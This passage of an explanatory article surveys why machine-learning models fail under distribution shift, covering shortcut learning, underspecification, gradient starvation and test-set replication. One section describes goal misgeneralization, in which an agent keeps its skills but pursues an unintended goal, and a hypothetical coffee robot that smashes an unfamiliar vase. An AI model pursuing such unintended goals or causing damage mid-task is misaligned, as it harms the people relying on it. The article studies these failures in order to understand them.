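# Misgeneralization under distribution shift and its explanations in terms of internal representations

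## Training performance, test performance and distribution shift

A machine-learning model is a function whose parameters are numbers that an algorithm sets by working through examples. The model is useful only if it also gives good answers on new inputs, an ability researchers call generalization. The standard test is to keep some examples out of training and count the model's errors on them. But these held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, while later inputs often come from a different hospital, year or camera. A model can therefore do well on the test and badly on later inputs, which is called misgeneralization. One common explanation is that the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes from an input on the way to an answer, fit the training data too closely to be of much use on other data.

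### The sampling gap and the shift gap

In supervised learning each training example is a pair: an input $x$, say a chest X-ray, and a label $y$, say "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The model $f$ turns $x$ into a prediction $f(x)$, and a loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ gives a number for how wrong the prediction is. With the simplest loss, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is just the error rate. (Training usually works with a smoother substitute, but error rates are easier to think about.) Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss on the $n$ training examples small:

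$$\hat{L}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, and the procedure empirical risk minimization. What a user cares about is the expected loss under a probability distribution $p(x,y)$, that is, the average over every example the source could produce, each weighted by its probability:

$$L_p(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

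As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, nobody has data on the whole population, so training minimizes the empirical risk in the hope that this also lowers the expected loss. A fresh sample from $p$ gives an estimate of $L_p(f)$ that can be quite precise. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) calculate that 10,000 test images are enough to estimate a classifier's accuracy to within about one percentage point, with 95% confidence.

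Now let $q(x,y)$ be the test distribution, the one that later examples come from. If $q$ differs from the training distribution $p$ in any respect, there is a distribution shift; examples from $p$ are in-distribution and examples from $q$ are out-of-distribution. The difference between later performance and training performance then has two parts:

$$L_q(f) - \hat{L}(f) = \underbrace{L_p(f) - \hat{L}(f)}_{\text{sampling gap}} + \underbrace{L_q(f) - L_p(f)}_{\text{shift gap}}.$$

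Suppose an X-ray classifier is trained on images from hospital A and gets 1% of them wrong. Its error is 4% on fresh images from hospital A and 30% on images from hospital B. The sampling gap is 4 − 1 = 3 percentage points, and the shift gap is 30 − 4 = 26. A team that tested only at hospital A would report an error of 4%, which is correct for hospital A but not for hospital B. Training on more X-rays from hospital A should shrink the sampling gap but is not guaranteed to shrink the shift gap. The main mathematical theories of generalization assume that training and test data share a distribution. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that no guarantees are available in the general case when the distributions differ.

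The split resembles one that Recht and colleagues use to compare an old test set with a new one. Theirs also includes an adaptivity gap, which accounts for a test error that is too low because researchers have long tuned their models against the same test set. "Fresh" data should therefore also have played no part in choosing the model.

A model can have a small gap between training and test performance and still perform badly. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that performs at chance in both training and testing, so its gap is zero. The survey adds that test data from another distribution may be harder or easier than the training data. If hospital B's scanner produces blurrier images, any classifier would lose some of the 26 points, and a radiologist probably would too.

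### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. Each standard kind of shift changes one factor in one of these products and leaves the other fixed.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes, $q(x) \neq p(x)$, but the right label for a given input does not, so $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a cat and dog classifier that is trained on photographs and then used on cartoons. In *label shift*, the proportions of the labels change, $q(y) \neq p(y)$, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. During an epidemic, for example, many more patients have the disease, but its symptoms are the same. Experimenters can also create label shift by resampling. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics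 under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) describes a test set of handwritten digits in which roughly 34% are zeros and only 2% each are sevens, eights and nines. *Concept shift* is a change in $p(y \mid x)$. The same soft drink is a "soda" in one part of the United States and a "pop" in another, so a system that learned the word in one region gives the wrong one in the other. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) also lists *sub-population shift*, where the data are a mixture of several groups and only the groups' shares change.

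Failures under concept shift are poor evidence of faults in a model. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes an extreme case in which the distribution of inputs stays the same but every label flips, so that cats are labeled "dogs" and dogs "cats". Nobody could detect this change from the inputs alone, and no internal representation would help. Failures that might reflect problems in the model's representations occur mostly under covariate shift, where the same rule is correct for old and new inputs but the model has learned a different one.

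In the cartoon example, however, if the training data contain no cartoons, then $p(x) = 0$ for every cartoon, and $p(y \mid x)$ has no definite value there for $q(y \mid x)$ to equal. The judgement that a cartoon cat is still a cat comes from people, not from the training data. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) makes this point formally, noting that the usual definitions of concept shift break down when training and test inputs do not overlap. It instead pairs training inputs with test inputs by optimal transport, which minimizes the total distance between paired inputs, and compares the labels within each pair. Unlike the textbook, *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) classifies the cartoon example as a change in the function that the model has to learn.

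The standard correction for covariate shift gives each training example the weight $q(x)/p(x)$, so that examples typical of the test distribution count for more. This can't correct for cartoons missing from the training set, because there are no cartoon examples to weight.

### Representation, final layer and linear probes

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. (Without the nonlinear step, the whole stack would collapse into a single linear map.) The last layer is usually linear, and it is convenient to cut the network just before it. *Dive into Deep Learning* treats everything up to the cut as the representation and the final layer as a linear predictor that acts on it:

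$$f(x) = W\,h(x) + b.$$

The vector $h(x)$ is the representation, and $W$ and $b$ are the final layer's parameters. Each row of $W$ produces the score of one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

The earlier layers are needed because a linear rule on raw pixels cannot recognize dogs reliably. Such a rule has to count brightness at a given position either always in favour of "dog" or always against, but a photographic negative of a dog still shows a dog. Training therefore has to find layers that turn the image into numbers whose weighted sums can distinguish the classes, and it learns these layers together with $W$.

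When such a network fails after a shift, the representation may lack the information needed to determine the label, or it may contain that information while $W$, fitted to the training data, gives it the wrong weight. Both faults produce the same wrong answer, so error rates cannot be used to tell them apart.

Researchers use linear probes to measure how well a label can be predicted from a network's internal activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced them as a general tool. To train a probe, researchers freeze the network, take the activations $h_k$ at some layer $k$, and train a separate linear classifier, $\text{softmax}(W_k h_k + b_k)$, to predict the label, where softmax converts scores into probabilities. In ResNet-50, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from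 99% on the raw input to 31% after the last block of layers.

A linear classifier can extract the label more easily from later layers than from earlier ones, even though later layers contain no more information. Each layer can only pass on or lose what it receives, so the pixels contain at least as much information about the label as any layer does.

A successful probe shows that information is present in an accessible form, but not that the network relies on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses this limit, noting that activations may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. A probe can also succeed when the network has learned nothing. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error dropped from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network.

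Failed probes are harder to interpret, because a probe can have low accuracy even when the representation contains the property. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that people often take low accuracy to mean the property is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a counterexample, in which researchers trained a network on move sequences from the board game Othello and then probed it for the state of the board. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for whether it was "my disc" or "your disc" reached 99%. The network had encoded the board relative to the player rather than by colour.

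Under distribution shift, the probe's training examples also matter. Training the probe on out-of-distribution examples tests whether $h(x)$ still separates the classes there. A probe trained only on in-distribution examples can fail after the shift for the same reasons as the final layer, so its failure is only weak evidence that $h(x)$ no longer separates the classes.

### Degrees and kinds of out-of-distribution data

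Any difference between $q$ and $p$ counts as a shift, so "out-of-distribution" covers both X-rays from a slightly older scanner and X-rays of a different species. These shifts differ partly in size. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) defines the size of a covariate shift through the cost of transporting one input distribution onto the other. But how new the data seem to a person can be a poor predictor of how hard they will be for a model.

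In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the formation energy of materials. Each task left a whole group of materials out of training, such as everything containing magnesium, and tested the model on that group. Most of the more than 700 tasks were easy. On one large database, a graph neural network achieved an $R^2$ above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, in 85% of the tasks that left out one element. They then examined where the test materials fell among the training materials in the network's representation. When magnesium was left out, 76% of the magnesium materials fell in regions that the training data covered well. When oxygen was left out, 87% of the oxygen materials fell outside such regions, and $R^2$ for those materials was close to 0.

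They therefore call data *statistically* out-of-distribution if some attribute is distributed differently than in the training data, and also *representationally* out-of-distribution if the data lie outside the region that the training data occupy in the representation. More training data reduced the error on tasks whose test materials lay mostly inside that region, but for hydrogen compounds, many of which lay outside it, going from 10,000 to a million training materials raised the error fivefold. The method is rough because it relies on a two-dimensional projection and a chosen density threshold, and density only loosely predicts the error on any single material. The representation also comes from the trained network, which could mistakenly place an unfamiliar material inside the training region.

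Whether a test is out-of-distribution depends just as much on what the training set contained, which is hard to know when the data were collected from the web. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, had a reputation for handling sketches and paintings well. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues filtered a web collection down to 57 million natural photographs and trained CLIP on those alone. Its accuracy on drawings, paintings and similar images was about 18%. When CLIP was trained on an equally large random sample of the unfiltered collection, at least 8% of which was such images, its accuracy on them was about 40%, and its accuracy on photographs was slightly lower. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness came from training on the kinds of images that were supposed to be out-of-distribution.

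It is harder to tell whether data are out-of-distribution for commercial models whose developers keep the training data secret. For these models, *OODBench* (2026) infers that data are out-of-distribution from a drop in performance. That may be the only option, but a label inferred from the drop cannot also explain it. The method also cannot show that a model copes well with a shift, because data on which the model performs well are never labelled out-of-distribution.

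### Policies, returns and levels

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled answers. It receives the state of an environment, such as the screen of a video game, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, so it also has a representation and a final layer. The return is the total reward from a given state onwards, often with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

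For a long time, many reinforcement learning researchers tested agents in exactly the environment they had trained in, which cannot reveal a gap between training and test performance. Measuring that gap requires a collection of levels, each a single generated instance of a game or task. Procgen, for example, is a suite of games whose levels a program generates from seed numbers. According to Kirk and colleagues, the usual procedure is to train on 200 fixed levels and evaluate on the full range. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) defines the gap as the mean return on the training levels minus the mean return on held-out levels. For losses the order is reversed, because a lower loss is better. The gap is a sampling gap if the same generator produces both sets of levels. If the test levels come from a different distribution,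 for example with new colours or camera angles, any further fall in return is a shift gap.

### Misgeneralization and its neighbours

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines misgeneralization for both classifiers and agents. A model's parameters determine which function it computes. Misgeneralization can occur when two settings of the parameters give functions that are equally good on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one training arrives at depends on the model's inductive biases (its tendency towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random initial values of the parameters. If training arrives at the wrong one, the model may perform very badly on the test data.

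*Dive into Deep Learning* describes a real case in which a startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Because samples from healthy men were hard to get, the startup collected them from university students. A classifier could separate the sick men from the students well by responding to the disease, but also by responding to age or hormone levels. Age and hormone levels are shortcut features here, because they predict the label in this data set but not among real patients.

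The definition also does not require the failure to look purposeful. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. When the researchers flipped its observations upside down at test time, it got stuck near the top of the map. When an agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than the intended goal, the failure is called goal misgeneralization.

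Misgeneralization under shift is easy to confuse with other failures, but the pattern of errors differs. The figures below are invented.

| Failure | Training examples | Fresh examples, same source | Shifted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misgeneralization under shift | 1% | 4% | 30% |
| Overfitting | 1% | 25% | 32% |
| Undertraining | 25% | 26% | 35% |

An overfitted model has learned accidental features of its training sample, so it performs worse even on new data from the same distribution. In the classical picture Rohlfs gives, training error keeps falling as a model becomes more complex, while test error falls and then rises. Read literally, the definition from Shah and colleagues also covers overfitting, because it allows the test data to come from the training distribution, but they mainly consider cases with a shift. An undertrained model performs poorly even on its training examples,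 because training stopped too early or the model was too simple, so it has no good training performance to lose on test data.

Errors in the training labels do not appear in such a table. If the radiologists at hospital A consistently mislabelled one condition, a model that learns to reproduce their mistake scores well against A's labels, on both the training images and new ones. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is a reward function that rewards the wrong behaviour. Shah and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, in which the feedback during training was correct.

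## Why good training performance does not fix the rule a model learns

Training adjusts a model according to its answers on the training examples. Two models that give the same answers there have the same training loss, however much they differ on other inputs. The underdetermination argument starts from this fact. Its premises are that many rules fit the training data equally well, that some of them disagree on other inputs, and that training still produces just one. If so, something other than the data determines which of these rules the model learns, and a low training error doesn't show which one it was.

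The first two premises are easy to check in a small case. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use a standard epidemic model with two unknowns. These are the daily rate $\beta$ at which an infected person infects others at the start of the epidemic, and the average number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early on, the number of cases grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 10$ both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day and fit the first weeks equally well. But the model predicts that about 23% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. In the paper's simulations, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which the fitting procedure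 started.

Testing a model on fresh data from the training distribution can reveal a rule that fits only accidents of the training sample, but it doesn't distinguish between rules that differ only on inputs the distribution rarely or never produces. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models with about the same error on fresh in-distribution data.

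In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out that far more predictors are consistent with a finite data set than are optimal for the world it came from. But training does not pick at random from the consistent predictors. The same count applies to new X-rays from hospital A, and classifiers usually get those right. As Maier and colleagues also say, a model generalizes correctly when its inductive bias matches the structure of the world. So the argument shows that the data alone do not guarantee the right rule, but it gives no estimate of how often training finds a wrong one.

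### The robot and the vase

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut, 2026) applies the argument to a robot that learns to make coffee on a worktop holding only mugs and ingredients. After training, someone leaves a vase on the worktop. A policy that avoids the vase, one that smashes it and one that treats it as empty space all behave identically in training, so the training data cannot distinguish them.

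*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) has an earlier vase example, in which a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The problem there is that the objective leaves out vases. In Plaut's version, even a heavy penalty for breakage in the reward function would not change what the robot learns, because there was no vase to break during training.

One reply is to train on broader data. Plaut accepts that adding vases to the training set solves the vase problem, but he objects that nobody can cover every situation in a general setting, and that new situations keep arising after training. This shows that some ambiguity will always remain, but it doesn't show that much of it will matter. CLIP's accuracy on drawings and paintings more than doubled when its training set included such images, so broader data can remove much of the ambiguity that arises in practice.

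Another reply is to build in a better inductive bias, such as a tendency to leave unfamiliar objects alone. The robot would then spare the vase, but it would also leave a paper bag lying on the coffee machine, and the training data can't show which of these is a mistake. The tendency may still be worth building in, but the reason for it has to come from outside that data, such as from the designer or from earlier training on text about what people value. If it comes from earlier training, this reply is a version of the first one.

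Constant supervision does supply the missing information when the robot needs it, so Plaut's objections to it are practical. He argues that there will be too many systems for people to watch, that people may react too slowly, and that an AI supervisor could also misgeneralize. He proposes instead that agents ask for help when they are uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation. This requires detecting such situations, and when he and his collaborators tested the idea in a video game, several elaborate detectors did no better than asking for help at random.

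### Colored MNIST, where the data favour the wrong rule

The vase was absent from training, but a model can also learn the wrong rule when everything relevant is present, if a shortcut feature predicts the training labels better than the core feature does. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a small example of this from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used it to test the training method the paper is named after, which looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments.

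Digits 0–4 get the preliminary label 0 and digits 5–9 get the preliminary label 1. Flipping a random 25% of these labels gives the final label $y$, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can predict $y$ correctly at most 75% of the time. Finally, each image gets a colour. The colour is red for $y = 1$ and green for $y = 0$ in 80% of cases in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% at test. In the remaining cases the colours are swapped.

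Ordinary training pools the two environments. Out of 2,000 training images, 1,000 from each, one would expect these numbers:

| | Colour gives the right label | Colour gives the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape gives the right label | 1,275 | 225 |
| Shape gives the wrong label | 425 | 75 |

A rule that follows colour is right on 1,700 of the 2,000 training images (85%), and a rule that follows shape is right on 1,500 (75%). Combining the two cues does not raise accuracy above 85%, because colour is right on 425 of the 650 images where they disagree, so the best policy is to follow colour every time. At test, the colour rule's accuracy falls to 10%, while the shape rule's stays at 75%.

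Results from real networks were close to this calculation. Arjovsky and colleagues found that networks trained in the ordinary way averaged 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% at test. The training accuracy is above 85%, the most that shape and colour together allow, so the networks must also have fitted details specific to individual training images. When the same kind of network was given only greyscale images, its test accuracy was 73.0%.

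Colour was the right thing to learn on the training distribution, although the example is often told as a story about a network that learned the wrong thing. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) points out that $p(y \mid x)$ differs between the environments, which makes this a concept shift. A red 7, for example, has the label 1 with a probability of 94% in the pooled training data but only 25% at test. In the test environment, reading the colours backwards would be right 90% of the time, which is better than even the shape rule. The advantage of the shape rule is that it works equally well in all three environments. The training data contain some evidence of this, since the reliability of colour differs between the two training environments and that of shape doesn't, but pooling the data discards it.

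D'Amour and colleagues call such cases structural failures, because the model with the lowest in-distribution error has to use the shortcut. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. A surgeon may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so the ink carried extra information, but a lesion that no doctor had examined would have no ink.

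### Shortcut learning and simplicity bias

In many tasks there is no such conflict, and a model could achieve the lowest possible training error without any shortcut. A photograph of a cow, for example, usually contains everything needed to recognize the cow, whatever the background. Networks often use shortcuts anyway. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), the term *shortcut learning* comes from Geirhos and colleagues (2020), and an earlier example comes from McCoy and colleagues (2019), who found that the language model BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another by cues such as the words they share. D'Amour and colleagues summarize the 2020 work as saying that many predictors do well on in-distribution tests but only some match the intended solution, and that seemingly arbitrary choices, such as the optimization procedure, can make some predictors easier to reach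 than others.

Simplicity makes a rule easier to reach. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this with images that were half a handwritten 0 or 1 and half a photograph of a car or truck. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to determine the label. Four standard image networks all reached 100% accuracy by relying on the digit alone. Replacing the photograph with one from the other class had no effect on their outputs, while randomizing the digit reduced their accuracy to chance. The photographs were learnable on their own, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify cars and trucks without the digits.

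These networks followed a rule that fit the training data perfectly, so no training example contradicted it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that larger networks, regularization, adversarial training and ensembles had all failed to change the result in 2020. It reports that a spectral method, which treats the top ranks as the most important features, finds networks that use the photographs. The reliance on the digit was therefore a strong tendency of the training methods tested in 2020, not a limit on what such networks can learn.

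Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the tendency by treating learning as data compression. The cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to describe the labels once the rule is known. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is wrong on 10% of examples, while the core rule takes 500 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the shortcut's errors costs about 0.47 bits per example, so for $n$ examples the totals are

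$$10 + 0.47\,n \quad\text{and}\quad 500.$$

The shortcut gives the shorter total encoding up to about 1,045 examples, and the core rule does after that. If the shortcut were never wrong, as with the digits, its encoding would stay shorter no matter how many examples were added. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that networks moved from one feature to another in the same order as an ideal compressor. Their theory also predicts that more data can sometimes make things worse, because on a large data set, a complicated cue that holds only in the training environment can save more bits than it takes to describe.

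### Gradient starvation

The compression account describes which rule is favoured but not how training gets there. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a two-class problem with labels $y = \pm 1$, the usual loss on an example is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where the margin $m = y f(x)$ is positive if the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. The size of the example's contribution to the next step is proportional to

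$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

At the start, when $m = 0$, this factor is 0.5. Once a shortcut has raised the margin to 4, the factor is about 0.018, or 28 times smaller. The example then adds almost nothing to further learning, even for the parameters that would have picked up the core feature. Researchers call this *gradient starvation*, meaning that a feature learned early uses up the error signal that the model would have used to learn the others. The remaining signal comes mostly from examples on which the shortcut fails, and there may be few of them.

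In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) measured this kind of delay in small networks trained on strings of bits. The core feature, which determined the label, was a function of some of the bits, such as whether an even or odd number of ten particular bits were set. The shortcut was a simpler function of other bits that agreed with the label most of the time. The network learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or agreed with the label more often. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning considerably. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time. With a limited data set, slower learning meant worse final performance. Qiu and colleagues also found tasks in which the network learned both features at the same time,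 so a shortcut phase does not always precede a core phase. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a theoretical result in the same area.

If the course of training matters this much, settings that engineers choose for speed or convenience can change which rule a model learns. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that larger learning rates made networks rely less on shortcuts across many data sets and architectures. They trace the effect partly to examples on which the shortcut leads the network to a confident wrong answer. Such an example has a large negative margin, so the factor above is close to 1.

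The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into steps, also affects which rule a model learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared two optimizers on classifying digits in images with an extra pixel that gave away the label during training. When the pixel was faint, plain stochastic gradient descent did better because it concentrated on the more prominent feature, which was then the digit. When the pixel was bright, the newer optimizer Muon did better because it learned both features at once.

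### Shortcuts that are neither simpler nor more reliable

In the examples so far, the core feature was either noisy, as in Colored MNIST, or harder to learn than the shortcut. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks with neither problem. In these tasks the core feature predicts the label perfectly, a linear rule is enough to use it, and the shortcut is sometimes wrong. They showed two ways that linear classifiers can still come to depend on the shortcut.

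The first, a *geometric skew*, affects max-margin classifiers. Such a classifier uses the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and gradient descent tends towards this solution if it runs long enough on separable data. Suppose cows have $y = 1$ and camels $y = -1$, $x_1$ measures the animal's shape, and $x_2$ is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Because this majority is large, it includes some hard cases, animals seen at an odd angle, whose shape score is only $x_1 = 0.2\,y$. The few animals on the unusual background all happen to be easy, with $x_1 = y$.

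Using shape alone, the hard cases require a weight of $w_1 = 5$, since $0.2 \times 5 = 1$. Using the background as well, the classifier has to satisfy

$$0.2\,w_1 + w_2 \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad w_1 - w_2 \ge 1,$$

and the smallest solution is $w_1 = 5/3$, $w_2 = 2/3$. The length of this weight vector is about 1.8 instead of 5, so this is the max-margin classifier, and it is correct on every training example. Now put a hard cow on sand. Its score is $0.2 \times 5/3 - 2/3 = -1/3$, and the classifier calls it a camel, although the sign of $x_1$ would have given the right answer.

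Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to classify the minority by the core feature, divided by the size needed to classify the whole data set that way. If the shortcut takes the values ±1, its weight lies between $1 - 2\sqrt{r}$ and $1/r - 1$. In the example, $r = 1/5$, so the bounds are about 0.11 and 4. As the minority shrinks, $r$ approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. The theorem relies on larger data sets needing larger weights, which they observed on real images but did not explain. They suspect that larger sets contain more hard cases.

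The second way, a *statistical skew*, arises because training stops after a finite time. Suppose every animal is easy and the background matches the label with probability $p$. The max-margin classifier then ignores the background. But at the start of training all examples have about the same influence, so the first steps push the weights in proportion to the average of $y x$, which is 1 for shape and $2p - 1$ for background. With $p = 0.9$, the background's weight initially grows 80% as fast as shape's. Later steps correct this, but by then the gradients are tiny, and the background's relative weight falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. The relative weight at 1,000 steps would not halve until about a million steps.

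In this simple case, the leftover weight causes no errors as long as the background signal keeps its strength. It causes errors if the background becomes more vivid at test time or the animal is hard to recognize. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds the same factor in a linear model whose features have different strengths, $\beta_c$ for the core feature and $\beta_s$ for the shortcut. The shortcut dominates when $\beta_s(2p - 1) > \beta_c$, so at $p = 0.9$ it must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature.

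To test whether statistical skew also affects neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues added a shortcut to images so that it agreed with the label in exactly half of them. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying images creates no new hard cases, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the duplicated set nevertheless relied more on the shortcut, both for digits and for photographs of objects.

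They also describe a failure without any obvious shortcut. Most pictures in a set of cats and dogs were tinted blue and a few were tinted green, regardless of the animal. When all the test pictures were tinted green, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They attribute the drop to a less visible correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

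### Identical training, different models

If the training data don't determine which rule a model learns, repeating the training with a different random seed should sometimes produce a different rule. D'Amour and colleagues tested this in 2020 by training the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the examples. They then ran stress tests on all 50 models, including tests on heavily corrupted versions of the ordinary test images, with the corruption added artificially.

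The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The ordinary score did not reliably predict which copies would do best on corrupted images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, pairs of copies gave different answers for 51% of the images on average, compared with 16% on ImageNet.

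This is direct evidence that something besides the data determines which rule a model learns, as the underdetermination argument concludes. But chance explains only a small part of the failures. All 50 copies did badly on the pixelated images. Their average accuracy fell 56 points to 19.7%, with a spread of only 2.4 points across copies. The training data, architecture and training method, which all the copies shared, must account for most of the fall.

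A larger classifier first trained on 300 million other images was much more accurate on pixelated images, at 55.5% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Its accuracy on images with altered contrast varied more than ResNet-50's.

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All the models agreed well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But the models also associated some professions with women and others with men, and the correlation between these associations and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Someone who trained only one of these models could not have told from its test score how much it relied on gender.

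### When more data make predictions worse

Collecting more data from the same source, a standard remedy for poor performance, would not help with Colored MNIST, because colour would still be the better predictor in new images from the two training environments. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (2025), Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn work out exactly when additional data worsen performance in ridge regression, which fits a linear function while penalizing large coefficients.

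In training, the label is $y = \beta \cdot x$ plus noise. At test the coefficients are $\tilde\beta$ instead, while the inputs have the same distribution as before. Two numbers describe the change: the ratio of the lengths, $\kappa = \|\tilde\beta\| / \|\beta\|$, and the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors. With no data, ridge regression predicts zero for every input. With unlimited data, it learns $\beta$ exactly. If all input features are independent and have a variance of 1, the expected squared errors at test, leaving out the noise, are

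$$R_0 = \kappa^2 \|\beta\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad R_\infty = (1 - 2\kappa\cos\theta + \kappa^2)\,\|\beta\|^2.$$

$R_\infty$ is smaller than $R_0$ only if $\kappa\cos\theta > 1/2$. When the penalty is tuned for the training distribution, the error moves steadily from $R_0$ to $R_\infty$ as data accumulate. Below the threshold, each additional batch of data therefore tends to make the predictions worse, and a model that has learned nothing has the lowest error. The amount of noise does not affect the threshold.

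Suppose there are many equally strong features, and a fraction $q$ of them keep their effect at test time while the rest become irrelevant. Then $\kappa\cos\theta = q$, and more data help only if more than half of the features keep their effect. With $q = 0.3$, the error rises from $0.3\,\|\beta\|^2$ with no data to $0.7\,\|\beta\|^2$ with unlimited data.

This model has no hidden layers, so it learns no representation. It also has the correct form and the best possible penalty for its training data. A large shift gap, even one that grows with more training, is therefore not by itself a sign that a model's internal representations are at fault.

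When features differ in variance, test error can change direction as the amount of training data grows. A model learns the effects of high-variance features first because it needs less data to learn them. If only the effects of low-variance features change at test, the error can fall at first and then rise as the model begins to use those features. If only the effects of high-variance features change, the error can rise first and fall later. Nguyen and colleagues also found the basic pattern in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained a transformer to infer a linear function from example pairs in its input, then changed the function for the final question. More examples improved the answer when the change was small and made it worse when the change was large.

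## Measuring the gap in supervised learning

To measure a shift gap, researchers need test examples from outside the training distribution, and what the gap means depends on how they obtain those examples. They can repeat the original data collection, distort existing test images, or collect data from a new environment such as another hospital. They can also report accuracy on the group where the model performs worst, instead of the average.

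### ImageNetV2: collecting the test set again

For almost ten years, researchers compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test photographs. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave crowd workers closely matching instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, and sampling error could account for only about one point of that. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, from 56.5% to 44.0%.

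Recht and colleagues think the drop in accuracy on the new test set more likely comes from a difference between the two distributions than from researchers' years of tuning models against the old test set. If tuning were the cause, the newer models, which had more tuning behind them, should have lost the most. Instead, each additional point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. They acknowledge that tuning might still account for an equal loss in every model.

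They also found one place where such a difference could arise. The workers had picked out the images of a given class from a grid of candidates, so every image had a selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it. ImageNetV2 matched the frequencies of the original test set. From the same candidates, Recht and colleagues assembled two more sets, again keeping only correctly labelled images:

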